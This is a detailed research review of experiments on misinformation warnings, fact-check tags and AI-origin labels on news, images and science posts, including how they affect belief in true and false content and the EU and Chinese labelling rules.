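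These changes are tiny. The gain for true headlines was about the same size as the gain for untagged false ones, and far more of the untagged headlines on an ordinary news feed would be true. The implied truth effect can therefore raise trust in accurate information, the opposite of the backfiring that people worry about, but it also raises trust in the false stories that fact-checkers miss.

Warnings can raise or lower average belief in false headlines, depending on how many of those headlines are tagged. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings raise it if fewer than a third are tagged. Calculating directly from their results gives a break-even point of about 26% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. Coverage on real platforms can be far lower. On Instagram, for example, Community Notes covered 3% of the false posts on one fact-checker's list. But both experiments tagged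 at least half of the false headlines, and the increase in belief should be smaller if users realise that most posts go unchecked.

According to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook took more than three days to add the "Disputed" tag to a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. During that time, a false story could seem more credible because other stories were tagged and it was not. The same applies to misleading stories that fact-checkers never tag because the individual facts in them are true.

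### Marking true stories as verified

In the second experiment, the researchers asked about sharing instead of belief. In 2019, 1,568 Americans who were willing to share political content on social media each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no marks. A second saw "FALSE" stamped in red on 12 of the false headlines. A third saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. All participants learned at the start that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines.

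The table gives the share of headlines that people said they would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When some false headlines had stamps but no true ones did, willingness to share the unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as it fell for the stamped ones. After the task, 38.3% of this group said they had thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps.

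The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicted, but they also made people less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps. Willingness to share true unstamped headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. Perhaps people didn't want to be seen sharing something without a stamp when verified stories were available. Sharing depends on reputation as well as belief, so this result doesn't show that people thought the unstamped headlines were less accurate.

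Adding "TRUE" stamps was still worthwhile overall because it reduced sharing of false headlines more than sharing of true ones. Across headlines with and without stamps, people would share an average of about 17% of the false headlines when they saw both stamps, compared with 21% when they saw only "FALSE". For true headlines, the averages were 43% and 44.5%.

This depended on stamping three-quarters of the true headlines. Compared with no stamps at all, sharing rose 5.1 points for true headlines stamped "TRUE" and fell 5.7 points for true headlines left unstamped. If those effects stayed the same, fact-checkers would have to verify more than half of all true stories before the stamps increased sharing of true stories overall. That seems out of reach for a platform where most posts are never checked. Sharing of unstamped stories might fall less if people knew that verification was rare, but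 the experiment tested only one rate of stamping.

### Why Clayton's experiment found no effect

Clayton and colleagues found that tags did not measurably change belief in untagged headlines. This does not necessarily contradict Pennycook's first experiment, where the implied truth effect was so small that Clayton's study could easily have missed it. An effect of that size would raise belief by only 0.03 points on Clayton's four-point scale.

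Clayton's two estimates for the true headlines, which were all untagged, were increases at least about that large, but neither was statistically significant. That experiment also had far smaller groups than Pennycook's, and each person rated fewer headlines. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a subtle tag has at most a small effect on belief in other headlines, though Pennycook's second experiment shows that bold stamps can have a larger effect on sharing.

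### Unlabelled images

AI-origin labels raise an equivalent worry, called the implied authenticity effect, that people take unlabelled images for real ones because other images carry an AI label. This matters because platforms can't find every AI image. For example, the metadata that identifies one can disappear when someone takes a screenshot.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had images made or altered with AI, and six had real photographs from news outlets. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each image had happened, and the researchers scored these ratings from 0 to 1.

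Both labels lowered the ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the increase for real photographs was statistically significant. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to establish whether most of the gain goes to real photographs. If it does, the labels are helping people tell real photographs from AI images.

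Their participants were also young (31 on average) and skilled with the internet, so the results may not hold for older users. The images were carefully chosen, but one showed the activist Greta Thunberg with a sign whose wording someone had changed. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been ordinary photo editing, in which case "AI-generated" would have been the wrong label.

Larger experiments have found effects of different sizes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, but they attribute this to two opposing reactions. Seeing labelled images made people more inclined to assume that unlabelled ones were human-made,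 but also more suspicious of images in general. If so, the overall effect on a real platform could go in either direction, depending on how often people see labels and how much they already worry about AI.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI labels were present, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. These posts were correctly left unlabelled. It seems that people took a label on an image as a judgment about the claim, and the absence of a label as a sign that the claim was true. Even if a platform labelled every AI image correctly, people would still be more likely to believe a false caption on a real photograph.

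The labels reduced belief in true claims with AI images, without a compensating rise in belief in true claims with human-made images. People who saw labels were therefore slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none (d′ was 0.41, compared with 0.47). Their response bias did not measurably change, so the labels did not produce general scepticism. Half of the posts had AI images, and half of the claims were false in both the AI and the human-made posts, so an AI label gave no clue to whether a claim was true. Labels would work better on a platform where AI images mostly accompany false claims.

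People continued to rely on the labels even when some were wrong, although most people in the survey thought that even occasional mistakes would make users lose trust in the labels. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before the survey, one participant said that a single mistake would destroy their trust. But the AI images in the survey were realistic, and participants may not have noticed that any labels were wrong. Of the 897 people who answered a question about which mistake is worse, 301 chose an unlabeled AI image, 156 chose a labeled human-made image, and 426 thought they were equally bad.

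## Fact-checks and media literacy tips in three countries

Warnings about misinformation also appear as standalone posts and articles, such as a fact-check of a politician's claim or a news report on the dangers of fake news. Reading one may make people more suspicious of whatever they read next, even if it is true. Hoes and colleagues tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and surveyed the Americans again a week later.

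### Six kinds of post

Between late August and late October 2022, about 2,000 people in each place read two Facebook posts on a mock news feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six treatments or a control group, with roughly 300 people per group in each place.

The treatments were fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, each in a common version and an alternative that the researchers hoped would do less damage. Fact-checks commonly emphasise who made a false claim, which might lower trust in politicians or the media, so the alternative focused on the claim itself. The common tips, like Facebook's, taught people to spot fake news, while the alternative tips taught them to spot biased reporting. News coverage often presents misinformation as a threat without mentioning how little of it most people see, so the alternative coverage added that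 it was not widespread.

Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). The researchers had made up the false claims so that no participant could have seen them before. Participants also rated their trust in journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, university professors, social media and the government, from 1 to 7.

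### Belief in true and false claims

The table shows how each treatment changed average accuracy ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Treatment | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on the source | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check focused on the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
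| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News coverage with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, no treatment had a statistically significant effect on either kind of claim, although the estimates pointed in similar directions.

Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that "all interventions successfully reduce belief in false information" and that they also harm the credibility of factual information. The detailed results are less consistent. Across 18 comparisons with a control group (six treatments in each of three places), belief in false claims fell significantly in seven and belief in true claims in eight, but both fell in only four. Three of the treatments in Poland lowered belief in true claims without measurably lowering belief in false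 ones.

With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects, so a dash in the table doesn't mean that a treatment was harmless. Belief in true claims dropped significantly in eight of the 18 comparisons, far more than chance would normally produce if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because all six treatments in a country share one control group. If the Polish control group happened to give the true claims high ratings, every treatment in Poland would look more harmful than it was. The American results offer some reassurance, since they are much the same with a different control group.

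The differences between treatments are less reliable. The fact-check focused on the claim did not measurably lower belief in true claims in the United States, but had one of the largest such effects in Poland. The fact-check focused on the source showed the opposite pattern. The common and alternative versions almost never differed significantly, but a separate Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of some differences, so Hoes and colleagues advise caution on this point. The versions differed only subtly, and 30% to 38% of participants in each place failed a question checking whether they had taken in the treatment.

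The drops in belief in true claims (0.10 to 0.16 points) are close to the 0.12-point drop that Clayton and colleagues found for a general warning, also on a four-point scale. However, the tips for spotting fake news, the treatment most like that warning, did not measurably lower belief in true claims in either country.

The results for fact-checks are more surprising, because Clayton's tags on individual headlines had no measurable effect on true headlines. The placement of the fact-checks may explain the difference. A tag sits beside the headline it refers to, and readers can see that other headlines have none. In the experiment by Hoes and colleagues, people read the fact-checks first and then judged a list of unlabeled claims, so they had to decide for themselves how far the lesson applied.

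### Did people get better at telling true from false?

Hoes and colleagues also calculated discernment from people's average ratings. Only the two fact-checks in the United States improved it. News coverage without context worsened discernment in Poland, where it lowered belief in true claims but not measurably in false ones. The other treatments had no clear effect in either country.

Even the successful fact-checks might do more harm than good on an ordinary news feed. The fact-check focused on the source lowered Americans' belief in false claims by more than three times as much as their belief in true ones, but its net effect would still be harmful if only 5% of items were false. The one focused on the claim had no measurable effect on belief in true claims. But if 5% of items were false, a drop of just 0.02 points in the ratings of true claims would cancel its benefit, and the experiment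 was much too small to detect a drop of that size.

The discernment scores are differences between average ratings, so they have the weakness that Higham and colleagues identified. Each person also rated only five claims, so one unusual claim could noticeably affect the result.

Another problem with the Polish figures is that the standard deviations (a measure of spread) are impossibly large for both the true and the false claims. If ratings run from 1 to 4 and average 1.26, their standard deviation can't be more than about 0.84, yet the paper gives 1.11 for the false claims. The calculation may have counted missing answers as zeros. The confidence intervals around the Polish estimates are about as narrow as the American ones, which suggests that the error is confined to the summary figures, but the error is still a reason to put more weight on the American results.

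It isn't clear why Hong Kong was different. Hoes and colleagues point out that only 9% of participants there were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two samples, and that younger people may be more used to seeing corrections. They also suggest that political opinions in Hong Kong are unusually stable. The experiment tested neither explanation. Older Americans rated both true and false claims lower than younger Americans did, but that doesn't show that warnings affect them more.

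### Trust in institutions, and a week later

Most of the treatments did not change people's trust in institutions in any of the three places, whether the researchers averaged all seven institutions or looked at each one separately. The University of Zurich, where Hoes works, called for educating people "without leading them to dismiss otherwise reliable information and sources outright" when it announced the study. The experiment provides some evidence that people doubted reliable information, but little evidence that they lost trust in its sources.

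This evidence that warnings leave trust intact is weaker than it may seem. Judging by the spread of the American answers, a comparison between groups of this size would reliably detect a drop of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, but could miss a smaller one. People also form their opinions of scientists or the government over many years, so two Facebook posts are unlikely to change them much, though years of such posts might.

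When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. People no longer doubted either the true or the false claims more than the control group did. The effects may have lasted for days or for only a few minutes, since there was no survey in between. Hoes and colleagues did not run a follow-up in Poland or Hong Kong.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence for blanket distrust. Scepticism about true claims rose slightly in two of the three countries, and the rise had disappeared within a week in the only country where researchers checked whether it lasted.

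### An experiment with only true headlines

Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, asked people to rate only true headlines. They argued that this is closer to what people see in daily life, and that including false headlines might make participants suspicious of the true ones.

In January 2022, 1,305 Americans in five groups rated the credibility of four true news items from 0 to 100. Before rating them, the control group read about the restoration of a historical painting. A second group read an article containing misinformation, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a powerful elite controls the media. A third group read the same article followed by a fact-check. A fourth read a warning that misinformation was spreading and threatened the information environment, and a fifth read a message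 that put the threat in proportion.

People who read the warning and people who read only the misinformation both rated the true headlines lower than the control group did. People who read both the misinformation and the fact-check, and people who read the message putting the threat in proportion, did not rate the headlines significantly differently from the control group.

The effect of the misinformation may have little to do with distrust. It came mainly from participants who read about climate change, and the headlines they rated all fitted the view that humans are responsible for it. Someone persuaded by the article would find those headlines less credible without becoming more suspicious of news in general. This doesn't explain the effect of the warning, because the warning never disputed what the headlines reported.

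All the headlines were true, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have lowered belief in false ones more. It adds to the evidence that a general warning can make people doubt accurate news, and it agrees with Clayton's finding that correcting particular claims doesn't necessarily do so. Given these findings and the mixed results from Hoes and colleagues, the evidence that fact-checks reduce belief in other, accurate claims is weaker than the evidence that general warnings do.

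Across all groups, the true headlines received an average rating of 55.7. Van der Meer and colleagues find it concerning that people gave accurate news such middling ratings. But the researchers had removed the news outlets' names, and a rating near the middle seems reasonable for an unfamiliar headline from an unknown source.

### A smaller experiment with a weaker result

*The (Un)Intended Consequences of Emphasizing the Threats of Mis- and Disinformation* (Hameleers, 2023) reports an experiment from March 2020 with 377 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Half read a message that warned about false information and advised them to check a story's source, facts and arguments. The other half read a recipe. Everyone then read one article, either accurate or false, and rated its credibility on a seven-point scale. The false article was hostile to immigration.

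| | Accurate article, no warning | Accurate article, after warning | False article, no warning | False article, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.33 | 3.87 | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Netherlands | 4.06 | 4.02 | 4.33 | 4.02 |
| Both countries | 4.21 | 3.95 | 3.93 | 3.72 |

Across the two countries, the warning lowered the rating of the accurate article by 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. But Hameleers reports significant harm among the Americans. The warning lowered their rating of the accurate article by nearly half a point and barely changed their rating of the false one, halving the gap between the two.

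That result comes from only 188 Americans, about 47 in each of the four groups, and the drop is only about twice its standard error. It would be borderline if it were the only comparison in the paper, and there are several others. In the Netherlands, the warning lowered the rating of the false article by 0.31 points and that of the accurate article by only 0.04. Those changes were not significant, but they are the opposite of the American pattern.

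The difference between the countries may be real. *Striking the balance between fake and real*, a later study of media literacy messages, suggests that their effectiveness may depend on matching them to people's existing trust in the media. Hameleers chose the two countries partly because trust in news is much lower in the United States. But an experiment with one warning and one article of each kind can't establish the difference, and Hameleers calls the evidence limited and preliminary.

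Other writers have not always repeated that caution. HIIG's *Disinformation are we overestimating ourselves*, which argues for more balanced warnings, cites the paper as evidence that indiscriminate warnings can make people doubt accurate information. This fairly describes the American result, but not the experiment as a whole.

### Are people trusting to begin with?

Both Hameleers and van der Meer and colleagues explain their results with the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Van der Meer and colleagues cite a review of experiments on lying in which people correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. A warning about misinformation might make people suspicious enough to stop assuming that others are honest.

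In experiments, people may already be somewhat wary of news before they see a warning. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the results. But in 203 of them, people were more likely to reject a true story than to believe a false one, usually by a small margin. The high share of false news in experiments may explain some of this. A warning in an experiment therefore often makes already wary people slightly warier, and it may affect people differently when they are scrolling through a feed and not thinking about accuracy.

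### Pooling the evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the three-country experiment. The closest substitute is the reanalysis of many experiments planned in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* Pfänder and Altay listed 13 experiments in their data in June 2025 and said it was not yet clear whether the interventions helped people tell true from false or only made them more sceptical.

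The answer is firmer for inoculation games and videos. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* found that they improved discernment without causing general scepticism. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation can be used widely "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust".

This goes too far in the other direction, because a measure of response bias doesn't show whether people came to distrust journalists or scientists, or how seeing such messages every week would affect them. The results do suggest that teaching people about misinformation doesn't inevitably make them sceptical of true news. Games and videos do better than short warnings, perhaps because they give people practice or examples, which short warnings usually don't.

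### What repeated warnings might do

Two posts are very little compared with what people see over several years. Hoes and colleagues counted 1,979 articles mentioning "fake news", "misinformation" or "disinformation" in major American newspapers in 2010, and 9,012 in 2017.

Repeated warnings could keep people sceptical even though the effect of each one fades quickly. Suppose one warning lowers ratings of true claims by 0.1 points, half of that effect disappears each day, and the effects of multiple warnings add up. Someone who sees a warning every day would eventually rate true claims 0.2 points lower just after each warning and 0.1 points lower just before the next. But a week after a single warning, less than 0.001 points of its effect would remain, so a follow-up like the American one would detect no effect.

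In this example, the scepticism would disappear within days if the warnings stopped. But each warning might also leave a small permanent effect, and over the years these effects could add up to something like blanket distrust. Or people might get used to warnings and stop noticing them, in which case the hundredth would do less harm than the first, but also less good. The experiments by Hoes, Hameleers and van der Meer and their colleagues can't show which of these would happen, because each person took part in only one round of treatment.

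The experiments also can't detect harm done by earlier warnings. By 2022, people in the control groups had been hearing about fake news for years. If this had made them more sceptical, it had presumably made people in the treatment groups more sceptical too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

Surveys can't establish why trust in the news is low. Hameleers cites a finding from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, that 42% of people across 46 countries trusted the news most of the time in 2022, and only 26% in the United States. Warnings about misinformation may have contributed to low trust, but so may political polarisation, politicians' attacks on the press, and journalists' own mistakes. To isolate the effect of warnings, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see more or fewer of them for weeks or months, and keep measuring belief in true claims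 and trust in institutions after the extra warnings stopped.

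## AI-origin labels on news and science posts

If readers treat an AI-origin label as a warning, they will put less trust in accurate AI-written items and in human-written items labeled by mistake. The question is more pressing now that Europe and China require such labels by law.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and it has been under human review or editorial control.

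A late amendment extended the deadline for adding the marks to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August (Lewis Silkin, a law firm, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That deadline has now passed. The extension never applied to the labels that deployers must show to the public, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Providers that fail to add the marks risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

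The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026. Deployers that sign it agree to use an icon or label that people will notice immediately (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

In March 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration and three other government bodies issued rules requiring service providers to label AI-generated content. The rules took effect that September.

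Both sets of rules are about the origin of content. In the EU, an accurate AI-written summary of a new tax law needs a label if no editor has checked it, but a false article written by a human on the same subject does not need one. The Commission says it aims to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation", and labels can help by stopping people from mistaking a fake video for a real recording. Whether a label on text helps depends on how readers interpret it.

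Many AI-made posts still have no label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which researchers uploaded content with standard AI markers to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of the uploads received a label.

### Headlines labelled as AI-generated

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports the most detailed evidence on text, from two experiments with 4,976 people in total. The first, in 2023, had 1,976 American participants and used 16 news stories, half of them true. Each story had its original headline and one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Every participant saw eight human-written and eight AI-written headlines, laid out like Facebook posts without the name of a news outlet. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them,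 both on a scale from 1 to 6.

A control group saw no labels. Three other groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all eight AI headlines, on only four of them, or on four AI headlines and four human-written ones. A fifth group saw no AI labels but saw every false headline labeled as false.

The table compares labelled headlines with the same kind of headline in the control group, combining the accuracy and sharing ratings.

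| Label | Headlines that carried it | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated (correct) | AI-written, true and false | −0.17 |
| AI-generated (wrong) | Human-written, true and false | −0.18 |
| False (correct) | All false headlines | −0.56 |

The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines as much as those of AI-written ones. Readers apparently could not tell when a label was wrong, or had no reason to check.

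People in the control group rated ChatGPT's versions as 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The correct AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled this advantage.

Under the break-even formula, a label that lowers belief in true and false items equally does more good than harm only if more than half of the labelled items are false. The share of labelled AI text that is false may be higher or lower than the 5% estimated for news as a whole.

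The "false" label had about three times the effect of the "AI-generated" label. When Altay and Gilardi compared the two on the same false AI-written headlines, ratings were 0.41 points lower with "false". People did not take the two labels to mean the same thing. Labelling an AI-written story "AI-generated" is a weak substitute for labelling it "false" when a platform knows it is false.

### What readers think the label means

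"AI-generated" could describe an article that a journalist wrote and an AI tool polished, or one that no human ever read. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, in March 2024, tested which of these readers had in mind. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated ten headlines for both accuracy and sharing. One group saw no labels. The other four saw labels on all the AI headlines, and three of those groups first read a definition of "AI-generated":

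- In the weak definition, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- In the medium definition, a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- In the strong definition, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points with no definition and by 0.08 with the strong definition, compared with a group that saw no labels. With the weak and medium definitions, it had no measurable effect. People who get no explanation therefore react as if AI had done everything. When asked what the label normally meant, participants agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale). They mostly did not think AI had chosen the topic (3.29), so the writing was probably what bothered them.

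The result suggests that a label such as "AI-assisted, written by a journalist" would do less harm to accurate articles than "AI-generated". Small changes in wording don't seem to be enough, since one experiment used "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence" and the other used "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence", with similar results. Participants were also unusually likely to take in the definitions, because they answered a question about the definition and read it again before seeing any headlines, whereas few people scrolling through a feed would click on an icon to find out what it means.

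European law doesn't require a label on text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for, so compulsory labels should mostly appear on text that no human has checked. That brings the label closer to what readers assume it means, and some extra doubt about such text may be reasonable. But when a careful publisher voluntarily labels reviewed articles, readers are likely to imagine much less human involvement than there was.

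### Science posts in China

In an experiment in China, AI labels made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. Between March and May 2024, 433 people each read eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to X. Four were about food safety and four were about preventing heart and eye disease. Half of the posts in each set were accurate, and half repeated rumours that an official website had debunked. ChatGPT had written all of them, so an AI label was always correct. The survey software randomly selected which posts carried a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

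The notice lowered the ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by 0.71. Without the notice, people rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they in effect could no longer tell the two apart, rating false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

Most of the effect came from the posts about food. The figure for false health posts is not in the paper but follows from the other figures.

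| Subject | Change for true posts | Change for false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Food safety | −0.31 | +1.05 |
| Heart and eye health | −0.10 | about +0.37 |

The researchers suggest that people in China tend to see AI as objective and technically advanced, which makes factual-looking false posts more credible. They also suggest that people see AI as cold, which makes true posts less credible because a good explanation of science needs a human touch. Their data give the first idea some support. The notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable attitudes to AI, compared with 0.69 among people with relatively negative attitudes. But the researchers did not measure whether participants saw the posts as objective or cold, and it isn't obvious why objectivity would make only the false ones more credible.

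A simpler possibility is that readers paid less attention to the content after seeing the notice. Labelled posts were rated almost the same whether they were true or false, as they would be if people were judging the notice instead of the text. The researchers had also chosen false posts that scored low in a pilot test and true posts that scored high, so anything that made ratings depend less on content would bring the two groups' ratings closer together. Reduced attention doesn't explain why the ratings met so close to the level of the true posts.

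The Chinese experiment and Altay and Gilardi's both found that labels reduced trust in true items, but their results conflict on false ones. Chinese readers may differ from American and British ones. But the experiments also used different topics, labels and text lengths, and the Chinese participants knew in advance that some posts were incorrect. They were also young and well educated, with about half in their twenties and 85% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

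The Chinese result is tentative until someone repeats it. It rests on only four false posts, two on each subject, so an oddity in one of them could have changed the result a lot. The effect is also surprisingly large. The notice moved ratings of false posts by 18% of the scale's range, whereas Altay and Gilardi's "false" label moved accuracy ratings by about 12%. If the result holds up, AI labels on health posts would be harmful however many of the posts were false, because they would make people believe true posts less and false posts more.

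### Does the doubt spread?

AI labels would do far more damage if they made people doubt everything around them, but in both experiments Altay and Gilardi found no measurable effect on ratings of unlabelled headlines or on people's trust in the news. A small implied authenticity effect like the one found for images is still possible, since the range of plausible values in the second experiment runs from a drop of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.11.

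*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a British experiment that tested for wider effects on a better sample. Its participants came from a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, while most studies of AI labels use people who sign up to take online surveys. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like the BBC News website. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

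The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly lowered people's interest in learning more about the policy, but not their support for it. Concern about misinformation in online news did not rise (the estimate was a fall of 0.01 points), and the reported p-value implies that a rise of more than about 0.07 points is unlikely.

This is good evidence that one label on one article doesn't make people much more worried about misinformation. It is less direct evidence about belief in other accurate articles, because participants read only one. Many people may also have been worried already, and a general question about concern could miss a change in how they judge the next story. Altay and Gilardi's results for unlabelled headlines partly address these limitations and are consistent with this finding.

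Half of the British participants first read a short introduction to generative AI, which mentioned that news organisations had started using it. The label did less damage among these participants, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to do more. Their estimates imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.08 points among people who had read the introduction and by about 0.24 among those who had not. Perhaps the introduction made AI-written news seem more normal.

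If so, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024, when only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT every week. Altay and Gilardi point out that it could also grow. People who mostly encounter AI in misleading posts, or in news reports about them, may come to see the label as a sign of falsehood.

Mixing labelled and unlabelled content may make the penalty larger. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier study by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe a similar finding, in which telling people that AI had written an Airbnb host's profile lowered their trust only when they believed the profiles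 were a mix of AI-written and human-written ones. Real feeds are mixed, so experiments that show people a single labelled article may underestimate the penalty.

### Trust in people and organisations that disclose AI use

Readers can trust an article less when it has an AI label without thinking it less accurate. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans one of three articles that a company's AI system had produced, about the *Barbie* film, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation into Hunter Biden. Participants who saw a label disclosing the use of AI found the article less trustworthy than those who saw no label, but not less accurate or less fair.

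Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work, so labels may hurt news organisations most with their most sympathetic readers. Toff and Simon had expected something like this, reasoning that people who distrust journalists might welcome a machine instead.

Listing the article's sources removed most of the loss. This remedy is promising because readers can check the sources. But all the articles were real ones from a news service, and the experiment did not compare true articles with false ones. A list of sources might also make a false article look more trustworthy, especially if few readers check it.

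More disclosure doesn't always reassure people. LeeYouk cites a study in which detailed notices about AI use and human oversight led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they said they preferred the detail. This looks like a failure for a publisher, but the notices might have made readers' trust better calibrated if the extra checking helped them judge the articles more accurately.

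Readers also seem to doubt AI as a source whatever the subject. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) compared articles labelled as the work of AI with those labelled as the work of a human journalist. People rated the AI source as less credible for both political and non-political news, but the AI label made them less willing to share articles only when the news was political. The experiment divided 207 participants among four groups, too few to show much about how the subject affects readers' responses.

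Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people also trusted an individual less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A legal requirement to disclose may therefore not remove the stigma, even though it would apply to everyone who uses AI. These experiments measured trust in the person, not belief in what the person wrote.

Honest people therefore have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. A magazine creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed using AI to extend images to fit a page, partly because viewers might assume that AI had made the whole post. In another experiment, 547 people evaluated emails and social media posts. They thought it was important to disclose AI use but trusted the writing less when someone did. If careful users hide their use of AI to avoid this loss of trust, the remaining labels become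 less useful for identifying content that AI helped to make.

Hiding a message's AI origin also has risks. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages written by AI. Telling people at the start made the message less credible, and they retained 17% less of the information, but it did not damage the credibility of the institution behind the message. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. People who never found out did not suspect AI, so an institution that stays silent benefits until someone reveals the AI's role.

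When a health agency has accurate advice, disclosing AI use at the start weakens a message that people would benefit from believing, while a later revelation could weaken every message that follows. A later revelation looks worse for an agency that needs the public to trust it for years, though the experiment did not follow people for that long.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Researchers distinguish process-based labels such as "AI-generated", which describe how someone made an item, from harm-based labels such as "false" or "misleading", which warn that it may mislead. LeeYouk summarises experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. Harm-based and combined labels were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

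A label's wording affects what people think it means. In a survey by Epstein and colleagues, described by Toff and Simon, people associated terms like "AI Generated" with content made using AI, and "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" with misleading content. They also associated "AI Manipulated" with AI, so adding a harsher word to an origin label doesn't necessarily make it a clear warning.

The advantage of harm-based labels may depend on the kind of content. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, "false" had a much larger effect than "AI-generated" on headlines. But in the German Instagram experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief in images by about the same amount. One likely reason is that a headline can be true whoever wrote it, whereas a realistic image is usually evidence of an event only if a camera took it. Knowing that AI made the image removes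 most of its value as evidence, even if the event took place.

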